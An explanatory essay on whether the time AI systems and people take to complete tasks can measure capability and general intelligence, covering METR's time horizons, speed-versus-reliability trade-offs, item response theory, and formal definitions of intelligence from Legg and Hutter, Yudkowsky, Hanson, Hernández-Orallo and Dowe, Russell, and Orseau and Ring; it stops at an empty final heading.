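# Measuring capability by the time tasks take, and what it shows about general intelligence

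## Three ways to use time as a measure of ability

Completion time is how long a person or a machine takes to finish a task. Psychologists time people on puzzles, computer scientists time algorithms, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) report how many hours or days their systems needed to do a piece of work. All of them treat these times as evidence of capability, or what the person or system can do. The practice rests on two ideas. One is that a more capable mind finishes a given task sooner, and the other is that a more capable mind can finish tasks that take people longer. The two are easy to confuse because both involve measuring in minutes and hours, but they can rank the same two minds in opposite orders. How far either idea supports a conclusion about general intelligence, the ability to do well across many kinds of task, is a separate question.

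Time is attractive as a measure partly because two hours is twice one hour, for a person or a computer, whereas an exam mark of 80 does not represent twice the knowledge of a mark of 40. In ordinary life, we can also usually infer skill from speed. If two locksmiths open the same lock without damage and one takes a quarter as long, most people will think the faster one is the better locksmith. They are assuming that both did the same job equally well, with similar tools and without help.

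Those assumptions often fail for AI systems. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's model, took 11 days to write the first complete proof of the theorem that a computer can check. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that a newer model did the same job in 30 hours, almost nine times faster. But according to Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of agents (AI systems that use tools and act over many steps) wrote the first proof, in September, and 1,000 agents wrote the later one. If every agent worked throughout, the later run used 30,000 agent-hours, while a team of 50 working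 for 11 days would have used 13,200. These figures are rough because agents may sit idle, but the faster team may well have done more work in total. The drop from 11 days to 30 hours therefore does not measure how much of the gain came from a better model.

Customers can also pay for speed. The newer model has a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price per unit of input. This shortens completion times without changing the model.

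### Running time, human time and time limit

Much of the confusion comes from not specifying whose time is being measured. Running time is how long the system being tested takes to finish a task. It measures speed, and it depends on hardware, the number of agents and price as well as skill.

Human time is how long a skilled person takes to finish a task. Testers use it as a scale of difficulty, so a task that takes an expert a day counts as harder than one that takes a minute. It doesn't depend on how fast the AI system runs. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, bases its best-known measurement on human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measurement, the "time horizon", which is the human time of tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

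A time limit is how long the tester allows. The score is the number of successes within that limit, as in a school examination, and a different limit can produce a different ranking. People and machines may also face different limits in the same study. In METR's original study, people had up to eight hours for a task, according to a review on the programming blog emptysqua.re. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes AI runs limited by both time and tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes. The review concludes that the scores are more complicated than a race between a person and a machine.

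All three measures can apply to a single task. Suppose a skilled programmer needs five hours to repair a faulty program (the human time), a tester allows eight hours (the time limit), and an AI system makes the repair in 20 minutes (the running time). A faster chip might cut the running time to ten minutes without changing how hard the repair is. If the tester had allowed only 15 minutes, the system would have failed on the original chip.

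### What a two-hour time horizon means

A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people. The most common misreading is that it describes how long an AI system runs, so that a system with a two-hour time horizon would work for two hours and then stop. METR addresses this first in its frequently asked questions. On tasks that they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. METR explains that this is largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite, and they look up less. It does not publish exact running times because these vary greatly with the company that hosts the model and how the tester sets up the agent.

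In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measurement, METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. Because only serial labour counts, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one and finish within the hour. An AI system could spend weeks solving such problems and still have a time horizon of one hour.

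Records of everyday use show how much an agent's working time can differ from its time horizon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long its programming agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same period, was nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly. The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and METR's tests have no user who interrupts.

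Running time can rise or fall as systems improve. A more capable model may finish the same work sooner, as Anthropic notes, but users who trust it may give it more ambitious work that takes longer. A longer running time could therefore come from either a slower system or a better one.

### Speed against reliability

Comparing agents by running time also requires each agent's success rate, the share of its attempts at a task that succeed. Suppose agent A takes 30 minutes per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while agent B takes three hours and succeeds 95% of the time. Which agent is more capable depends on what happens after a failure.

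The first case is a task where anyone can check the result immediately and a failed attempt loses only time. If each attempt takes time t and succeeds with probability p, the agent must start again with probability 1 − p. The average time to a first success is therefore T = t + (1 − p)T, which gives T = t/p. That is 30/0.6, or 50 minutes, for A and 180/0.95, or about 189 minutes, for B. In the three hours B needs for one attempt, A can make six, with a 99.6% chance that at least one succeeds, so A is both faster and more reliable than B on this kind of task.

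Checking usually takes some time. If a person must inspect every attempt, the inspection time counts toward t for both agents, and it slows A more because A makes more attempts. B has the advantage once each inspection takes longer than about 3 hours 47 minutes.

The calculation also assumes that retries are independent and have the same chance of success, which is not quite true of real systems. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. If A's 60% success rate meant that it always solved six tasks in ten and never solved the other four, retrying would be useless and the average of 50 minutes would be wrong. A sensible user would run A once and switch to B if the check failed. That would take about 106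 minutes on average, provided B does as well on the tasks A fails as it does on others.

Now suppose an agent gets only one try and failure does serious damage, such as deleting the wrong database. B's success rate is 35 percentage points higher, but it takes two and a half hours longer, so B is the better choice whenever the difference between success and failure is worth more than about seven hours of running time (2.5 divided by 0.35). For many jobs it is worth far more. According to METR's January note, some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is difficult are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, which neither agent reaches.

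Agent C never finishes the task, so it has no completion time, and any ranking by speed needs a rule for failures. The simplest rule, averaging over successful runs only, can give badly wrong rankings. Suppose C instead succeeds by luck once in a hundred runs, in five minutes. Its average is then five minutes, which puts it ahead of both A and B. But a user who waits for a success, and stops each failing run after eight hours, will wait 33 days on average. If the user stops failing runs after one hour, the average wait falls to about four days, even though the agent is the same.

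Difficulties of this kind remain even when every answer is correct. In *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022) studied the choice between algorithms that always return the right answer but differ in how their running times vary. Choosing the algorithm with the lowest average time can mislead, because a few very long runs can dominate the average, and in practice people cut such runs short. They instead score an algorithm by its expected usefulness, which depends on how quickly an answer loses value with delay and on when the user is likely to give up. Two users with different deadlines can therefore rank the same algorithms differently and both be right.

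The treatment of failure also affects estimates of human time. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and leaves out those who failed, reasoning that they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. It acknowledges that its estimates would be longer if it treated a failed attempt of several hours as evidence that the task takes even longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the measurements and found that taking failed human attempts into account raises time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time, which is how long it takes for newly released models to double the best measured time horizon, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The rule for failures therefore matters much more for estimating how capable one system is than for estimating how fast the best systems are improving.

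### Ability, difficulty and the chance of success

The discussion so far has covered a single task, but testers normally use a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The simplest score is the share of tasks solved, which depends on how hard the tasks are. A system that solves 80% of an easy benchmark may be weaker than one that solves 50% of a hard one.

Item response theory is a family of statistical methods, first developed for testing people, that separates the test taker from the test. It gives each test taker an ability and each task (or "item") a difficulty, and places both on one scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

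chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73% and two more raise it to 88%, while two fewer lower it to 12%. Plotting the chance of success against ability gives an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Many versions of the model add a number for each task, called discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is. *AUDITA* (2026), which compares people and AI systems on questions about sound recordings, explains that a task with high discrimination separates strong test takers from weak ones more sharply.

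Ability and difficulty can't be observed directly, so the method estimates both together from a table of who solved what, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes. Tasks that only strong systems solve are rated difficult, and systems that solve difficult tasks are rated able. Because these estimates depend on each other, a computer searches for the combination of abilities and difficulties that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI tests, makes explicit that this is a different notion of capability from a plain average. An average is the share of correct answers, whereas item response theory estimates a hidden quantity that is supposed to have produced the answers.

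The formula does not include running time. On the task that A and B share, the Rasch model puts B about 2.5 units above A because B's success rate is 95% and A's is 60%, and it would do the same if B took a month. The usual analysis of time horizons also leaves out running time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, treat the time horizon as an application of item response theory and state that the time AI systems take plays no part in it.

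The time horizon adds a unit to the ability scale. An ability of 1.7 means little without one, because the scale's zero point and step size are arbitrary. METR ties the scale to how long tasks take humans, so a system's ability can be given in minutes or hours. Nguyen and Fithian call this the key idea of METR's chart and point to the older Lexile Framework, which does something similar for reading.

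### Whether the number means what it should

A unit that everyone understands can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 research articles on tests of language models, uses intelligence as an example. If a benchmark has high construct validity as a measure of intelligence, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent. If the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. This is true even of precise measurements. Timing typists to a thousandth of a second, for example, doesn't show whether they write well.

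Nguyen and Fithian argue that the construct validity of time horizons depends crucially on how human time relates to the underlying difficulty of a task. Tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for a computer. For example, copying out a long list by hand and finding one subtle error in a program may each take a person all afternoon, but a computer copies the list in an instant and may never find the error. METR's rule against counting many separate small problems as one long task removes some cases of this kind, but it cannot guarantee that the remaining tasks grow harder for an AI system in step with the hours they take a person.

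## Defining intelligence as results per unit of resource

Whether completion time can measure intelligence depends partly on what intelligence is, and most definitions leave out time. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Only five of the 18 by AI researchers mention speed, limited computation or limited resources. Legg and Hutter identified three common features, none of which concerns time or resources: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with its surroundings, helps the agent reach its goals, and depends on how well the agent adapts to new goals and surroundings.

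In *What is intelligence?* (2011), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems using limited resources, because many tasks become easy with unlimited computation. For example, a computer with unlimited time and memory could play chess perfectly by following every possible game to its end, and its programmer would need to know little more than the rules.

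### Definitions that include the cost

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. As a ratio, this is the goals achieved divided by all the resources used. The AI pioneers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined intelligence as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what looks to observers like an "immense search space", meaning a huge set of possible answers. In their ratio, a good-enough answer is divided by time alone, and the answer counts for more when there are more wrong answers to avoid.

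In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system gains new skills. In simplified form, his measure divides the skill gained by the system's built-in knowledge plus its experience, with more credit for tasks that differ from what the system has practised. If two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first scores higher. Chollet reasoned that skill alone is poor evidence of an ability to learn, because developers can produce skill at any one task with enough training data or by building in the solution. His formula leaves out computing time and energy, though he mentions that efficiency could be measured in those terms too. A system that learns from three examples after a week of computing can therefore score higher than one that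 needs a million examples but takes only a minute.

In October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering events towards outcomes that the agent prefers, and "cross-domain" means doing so in many kinds of situation. Efficiency is how far the agent achieves those outcomes, divided by the resources it uses. MIRI later adopted "optimization power divided by resources used" as a working definition in *What is Intelligence?*, while acknowledging that it was imprecise.

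In Omohundro's wording, intelligence is what a system can do within a limit on resources, like the time limit in an examination. Yudkowsky's wording divides results by resources, as miles per gallon divides distance by fuel. Division is much more demanding because it requires one number for the results and one for the resources. It also means that a system that achieves twice as much with twice the resources counts as exactly equal to the original.

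### Counting optimization in bits

Yudkowsky did have a number for the results. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts by ranking all possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them. He then counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and compares that count with the total:

optimization power in bits = log₂(all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

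One of Yudkowsky's readers worked through a puzzle with eight positions, of which one is best, one is second best and the other six are equally bad. Reaching the best position gives log₂(8/1), or 3 bits, because only one of the eight positions is that good. Reaching the second-best position gives log₂(8/2), or 2 bits, because two positions are at least that good. Reaching any of the other six gives log₂(8/8), or 0 bits. Each further bit halves the size of the target, so an agent with 20 bits can hit a target of about one in a million (Yudkowsky, 2008, *Optimization*).

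Bits from independent problems add up, so solving two of these puzzles means hitting one outcome in 64, or 6 bits. The same reader found it odd that a puzzle-solving machine would look twice as powerful after a second run, and suggested using the average per run instead. Bits also don't measure how much is at stake. Setting a single switch correctly counts as one bit, even if it decides whether the world survives.

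The calculation requires knowing what the agent wants and counting the outcomes, or weighting them if they are not discrete. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can do this exactly for most real problems, and offered optimization power as an ideal for practical measures to approximate.

The formula does not depend on time. Suppose one of a lock's 10,000 combinations opens it. Opening the lock takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, whether a locksmith works out the combination in a minute or a thief spends all night trying every one. Tim Tyler, commenting on *Optimization*, observed that if we ignore attempts, time and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

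This is why Yudkowsky wanted to divide results by the resources used. His main example was natural selection, which has produced butterflies that no engineer can build, but only through billions of years of trial and error. He thought that human engineers with the same 3.85 billion years and as many experiments would do overwhelmingly better. He also rejected a colleague's suggestion of measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input, because those are resources. Another reader objected that, by Yudkowsky's measure, amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that it would make him less powerful, and that if the man could still get his way without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

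### Ten million identical bits

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tested the numerator with two tasks in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Each task requires a system to output ten million binary digits. In the first, all neighbouring digits must match. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores log₂(2^10,000,000 / 2), or 9,999,999 bits.

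In the second task, the digits must form a music file that sounds pleasant. Far more strings qualify, so success earns fewer bits. But the song is the harder task, since a few lines of code can print ten million zeros almost instantly. Dividing by resources makes the result worse, because printing zeros also takes far fewer resources than composing a song, so a trivial program scores even further above a composer.

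Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people invent the short program immediately, without apparent effort. A solver that had to guess at random, with a tester that answered only yes or no, would find it harder to produce the identical digits than a song. He could also imagine a mind that finds singing music files very easy. He thought that people's sense of what is impressive is a complicated notion that should be built from the simpler notion of optimization.

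The reply is right about blind guessing, but useful tests often give more information than yes or no. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reader pointed out that the string would still be much easier if the tester rated each attempt on a scale from bad to good. If the rating is the number of neighbouring pairs that match, a solver can move along the string, flip every digit to the right of each gap, and keep the change if the rating rises. This takes fewer than ten million tests, whereas blind guessing would take about 2^9,999,999. Nobody knows a comparably simple procedure for improving a song one digit at a time.

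Shane Legg had raised the general problem a month earlier in the comments on *Optimization*. A tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if the space has a simple structure, such as a smooth slope leading to the best point, while a larger target in a smaller space can be almost impossible to find. Phil Goetz suggested the task of finding the point closest to the centre of a space. Each coordinate with 1,000 possible values adds about ten bits to the score, so 100 coordinates add up to about 1,000 bits, but the solution is still to set every coordinate to zero. Legg concluded that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

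Yudkowsky answered by separating how hard a problem feels from the optimization power used to solve it, and both from intelligence. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers made their effort once, but the machine had to find good moves in every game. Writing Deep Blue might feel trivial to a much better programmer, and it would still play just as well.

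This makes the measure consistent but much less useful for ranking minds. Optimization power measures how unlikely a result would be by chance, but we usually want to know how difficult the result is for an intelligent solver, which does better than guess. Chollet's definition handles Ord's string more sensibly. A program written to print zeros contains the whole solution before it starts, so its success comes from built-in knowledge and doesn't count as learning.

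In a later discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant argued that the measure already accounts for resource use, since a system that runs out of time or memory achieves nothing and scores zero. This is true when every system faces the same limit, but without a limit, the thief who tries every combination still scores as well as the locksmith.

### Hanson's objection to dividing

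The economist Robin Hanson asked how optimization power differed from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader later gave the extreme case of someone with very low ability who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can suddenly achieve more than Einstein. Yudkowsky answered Hanson by dividing optimization power by the resources used, which would include the money.

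Hanson replied that simply dividing by the resources used "makes little sense", and proposed that Yudkowsky think in terms of a production function. This is a formula that economists use to relate the output of a process to all its inputs at once:

output = f(input 1, input 2, …, features of the system)

A bakery's output, for example, depends on its ovens, its flour, and the number and skill of its bakers. Economists can ask how much output changes when one input rises and the others stay fixed, which is called a partial derivative. A second baker might add 200 loaves a day, while a tenth, with no free oven, might add none. The average number of loaves per baker hides this difference. For a mind, the inputs might be computing time, memory and information, and Hanson wanted to know how results change with each of them. He admitted that it is hard to group different tasks and inputs together,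 and to decide which inputs or features to call intelligence.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky agreed that dividing results by resources was "a very naive method" and gave a counterexample. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, on the same kind of problem and with the same goal. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thought the second was probably better designed.

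A comparison with blind guessing supports him. Suppose for simplicity that making and checking one random guess takes one operation. The best of N guesses will typically be about a one-in-N result, which is worth log₂N bits. Because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion, a trillion guesses give about 40 bits, so the first mind may be doing no better than chance. Two trillion guesses give only about 41 bits, and reaching 80 would take about a trillion trillion guesses. On a real computer, each guess would take many operations, so the first mind would be somewhat better than chance, but the second would still be far ahead.

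The ratio gives even stranger results for small efforts. A single random guess scores about 1.4 bits on average when there are many possible outcomes. If the guess counts as one operation, by the same simple accounting, its ratio is tens of billions of times better than either mind's. A system could therefore maximize its ratio by guessing once and stopping.

Yudkowsky countered that a partial derivative also divides the extra output by the extra input, and asked whether this was really much less naive. I think it must be, at least for this purpose.

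The derivative describes one stated level of resources with everything else held fixed, so using it does not require assuming that twice the resources should bring twice the results. To compare the two minds this way, we would need to know how each would do with the other's budget, which the example does not include. The same information is missing for the two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the newer model worked in a much larger team.

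### Putting a value on inputs and outputs

Yudkowsky's stronger reply concerned the numbers that would go into a production function. Economists usually deal with interchangeable goods, so two tonnes of steel are worth about twice as much as one. With information, however, two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and one sentence of an essay can't replace another. Yudkowsky asked how much someone has produced, and how much they have used, when they write a unique essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories.

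Economists can often avoid this question by using market prices, which put essays, steel and labour on one scale. Yudkowsky objected that this "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds". Somebody still has to judge what things are worth, and if investors judge badly, the prices will be wrong. Prices also cannot help us judge, for example, how intelligent a whole economy is, because that economy produced them, and a more capable system might value the same resources quite differently.

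He also considered using the agent's own valuations. Omohundro had pointed out that an AI system that allocates its resources well should gain nothing by moving a little computing power from one task to another, because it should already have made any move that helped. This gives the system something like an internal currency. But an outside observer cannot assume that the system allocates well, since that is part of what the observer wants to find out. If a system prefers two units of processing power to one unit of memory, memory may be worth less than twice as much as processing power, or the system may use its memory badly.

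These objections limit Hanson's proposal, but they don't solve the problems with Yudkowsky's. Like a production function, a ratio needs values for inputs and outputs, and it also needs each reduced to a single number. Yudkowsky admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", a way of telling people to consider the resources used. He wrote that he was really establishing an order based on better performance with the same resources, and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering.

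### Power and efficiency

Even a perfect measure of efficiency might not match what people mean by "intelligent". One reader of Yudkowsky's proposal imagined a supercomputer that thinks at a third-grade level and a phone that thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. The phone is far more efficient, but most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. The reader argued that "intelligent" refers to power in ordinary English.

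MIRI appeals to the opposite intuition. If two agents are equally able to get what they want, but one needs far fewer resources, that one seems to be acting more intelligently. The two cases are compatible because MIRI's agents achieve the same results, while the phone and the supercomputer do not. People can use resource use to rank equally able agents without letting a large enough saving make up for any lack of ability.

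The choice also depends on the purpose. A company that pays for a million simple answers a day may prefer the phone. But the phone's low cost doesn't help someone whose problem only the supercomputer can solve. When speed or cost matters, a tester can make it part of the task by limiting time or spending.

### Comparisons that survive

A partial ordering ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. One such ordering of minds places system A above system B if, on the same task and with the same goal, A does at least as well as B with no more of any resource, and either does better or uses less of some resource. This doesn't require deciding how much memory a given amount of time is worth. The ordering ranks MIRI's two agents, but it doesn't rank the phone against the supercomputer, or the mind that achieves 40 bits against the one that achieves 80.

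Running times fit the same pattern. Suppose three AI systems all repair the same faulty program correctly. System X takes 20 minutes on one chip, Y takes 20 minutes on four chips, and Z takes ten minutes on four chips. X ranks above Y because it uses fewer chips, and Z ranks above Y because it is faster. X and Z remain unranked because X uses fewer chips but Z is faster. Multiplying chips by minutes gives 20 for X and 40 for Z, but this favours X only if chips and minutes are interchangeable. They are not interchangeable for a user who needs the repair within 15 minutes, because X takes too long on one chip.

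Comparing X and Z requires running both on four chips. If X then takes six minutes, it is better at that budget and cheaper to run. If it still takes 20 because it cannot divide up the work, Z is better with four chips, though X may still be better with one. Measuring each system at several budgets traces part of Hanson's production function, and the curves for two systems can cross.

The systems being compared must also have the same goal. An agent that writes extra tests to make sure its repair will last may seem slow compared with one that stops as soon as the program runs, although it may be doing exactly what its user wanted. If Chollet is right, prior knowledge also counts as a resource, since a system that encountered the same fault in training may recall the answer while another has to work it out. When the task, goal, hardware, number of agents and relevant knowledge all match, and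 both systems succeed equally often, the faster one is better at that task. Running time only ranks the two systems, so one that finishes in half the time is not necessarily twice as intelligent.

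## Mathematical definitions and the place of computing time

If one system is better at chess and another at writing programs, comparing them on a single task cannot rank them overall. A single score for general ability requires choosing the tasks and deciding how much each one counts. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes every task that a computer could set and gives simple tasks more weight than complex ones. It leaves out the time an agent spends computing. Other researchers have included computing time in several ways, each of which changes what the score measures.

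### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's setting, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. In chess, for example, the observation is the position on the board, the action is a move, and the reward comes with a win. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

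- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses each action from everything it has observed so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including those with random events.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment over the whole future. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
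- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on one chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. Agents score higher under these weights if they follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. An agent that expected 58 would usually do badly, because environments with simple patterns carry most of the weight.

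A system with one narrow skill scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and the machine can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter calculate that a crude program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it would gain a little reward in almost every environment.

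The formula does not account for how long an agent takes to compute each action. The environment waits, so an agent that finds the right move after a century of calculation earns the same reward as one that finds it at once. Learning speed does matter when measured in turns, because an agent that needs fewer turns to discover a pattern can collect more of the reward. Legg and Hutter call this being "data efficient".

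Legg and Hutter judged that adding resource limits to their definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong". They reasoned that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already faces them, so a definition need not mention them. But if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, they thought it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argued that few people would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They wanted AI researchers to pursue efficiency as a separate goal.

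The argument about the rat is persuasive, but the word "superfluous" does not fit their formula. Physical limits would lower a slow agent's score only if the world changed while the agent was thinking, and the formula treats the world as unchanged during that time.

### The agent that never acts

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. At every turn, AIXI considers all the environments that fit its observations so far, giving the most weight to simple ones. It then works through every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

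Orseau and Ring concluded in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent built to this design "would compute forever, never taking any action at all".

Legg and Hutter offered AIXI as a theoretical upper limit and their formula as a definition of intelligence that a practical test could only approximate. For such a test, they suggested replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time. One candidate was Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Kt is computable, but it counts the time needed to simulate the environment, so the test would still ignore how long the agent takes to choose its actions.

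### Testing agents of any speed

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, argued that a definition of intelligence that ignores computing time makes it look easier to build than it is, since an exhaustive search could qualify. They designed an "anytime" test for people, animals and machines of any speed. The tester can stop it at any moment and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

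The obvious design gives every agent the same amount of time in each environment and adds up the rewards. A fast, mediocre agent can then beat a slow, good one. Suppose that rewards range from −1 to 1 and random actions average zero. One agent acts 1,000 times a second and averages 0.01 per action, barely better than chance. Another acts once a second and averages 0.9. After a minute the fast agent has 600 points and the slow one has 54, although almost every choice the slow agent made was good.

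Dividing by the number of actions restores the sensible order, 0.9 against 0.01, but it lets an agent finish with a positive average without learning anything. The agent can act once at random and stop if the reward is positive. If not, it keeps acting at random, as fast as it can, until its average rises above zero, and then stops.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevent this trick by counting fewer actions when an agent stops early. If its last action comes a tenth of the way through the period, only the first tenth of its actions count. An agent that acts ten times in six seconds and then rests for the rest of a minute is scored only on its first action. That action cannot have earned a positive reward, because the agent would then have stopped there.

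The full test also adapts to the agent. It starts with a very simple environment and a period of one microsecond. Each later period is 1.5 times as long as the one before. The complexity rises if the agent's average reward in the last environment was positive and falls if it was negative. The final score is the average over all the environments. A slow agent scores zero until the periods are long enough for it to act.

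Those early zeros have a large effect on the score. On this schedule, an agent that needs one second per action scores zero in the first 35 environments, which together take about three seconds. If it then earns exactly the same rewards as a machine that could act from the start, it has about a quarter of the machine's score after a little over four minutes, and just over half after a year. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe are right that speed matters less as the test gets longer, but with these settings its influence fades extremely slowly. A tester who knows roughly how fast an agent is can begin with longer periods. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts turns instead of seconds, which removes the agent's speed from the score.

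### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, instead held the machine fixed and compared the programs it could run. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, which he wrote with Subramanian in 1995, begins with the problem that a perfectly rational agent would have to choose the best action instantly. AI researchers had often settled for programs that return the best action eventually. A chess program of that kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on time.

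An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine would do better on average in the environments it is meant for:

best program = the l in L(M) that maximizes V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the set of environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected value of what happens. The machine runs only a limited number of instructions in each time step, or, as Russell puts it in *Defining Intelligence*, "a certain amount of computation before the world changes". If the program has not reached a decision by then, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action. A slow program gets a lower value because its actions come late, so in this setting Legg and Hutter's word "superfluous" does fit a separate penalty for time.

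Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures. The first takes two seconds and produces decisions worth 0.2, the second takes five seconds and produces decisions worth 0.5, and the third takes seven seconds and produces decisions worth 0.7. They prove that with a known deadline, the best program is the single procedure of highest quality that finishes in time. The best choice is therefore the first procedure for a three-second deadline, the second for a six-second deadline, and the third for an eight-second deadline.

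Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. The slowest procedure has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so running it alone is worth 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The five-second procedure is worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the quickest is worth 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The five-second procedure is therefore the best one to run alone, even though the slowest gives better answers and the quickest is more likely to finish in time.

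A bounded-optimal system is not necessarily capable, because the best possible program for a pocket calculator meets the standard as fully as the best possible program for a supercomputer. The definition is also hard to apply outside simple cases. Only finitely many programs fit in a computer's memory, so a best chess program for any given computer must exist, but Russell and Subramanian could not say which one it was. They proved their results for simpler cases, such as a machine that sorts each letter before the next one arrives.

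### Agents that are part of their world

Bounded optimality treats the agent's machine as fixed and separate from the world, but real computers overheat, lose power and get new chips. In 2012, Orseau and Ring combined Legg and Hutter's range of environments with Russell's limits by restricting the agent to a set amount of memory and a set number of computing steps per turn. They then placed the agent's program and memory inside the environment, where events could alter or destroy them. Finally, they had the environment carry out the agent's computations.

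In this last version, space-time embedded intelligence, the agent is a pattern in a larger world whose laws determine how fast it thinks. The definition no longer needs a time limit, only a limit on the length of the agent's initial program. The best agent is the program within that limit that leads to the most valuable future on average.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells, and its goal is to preserve a pattern inside it called the "heart". Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. Even a perfect defence is useless if the agent works it out after the glider has arrived. The best starting pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average.

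This definition includes options that the others leave out, such as an agent rebuilding the device it runs on so that it can think faster. But it also makes the agent's own ability harder to judge. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear once they begin to interact. If the environment happens to supply extra computing power, it may be impossible to say whether the agent succeeded because of its own ability or its surroundings.

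### Time saved by learning

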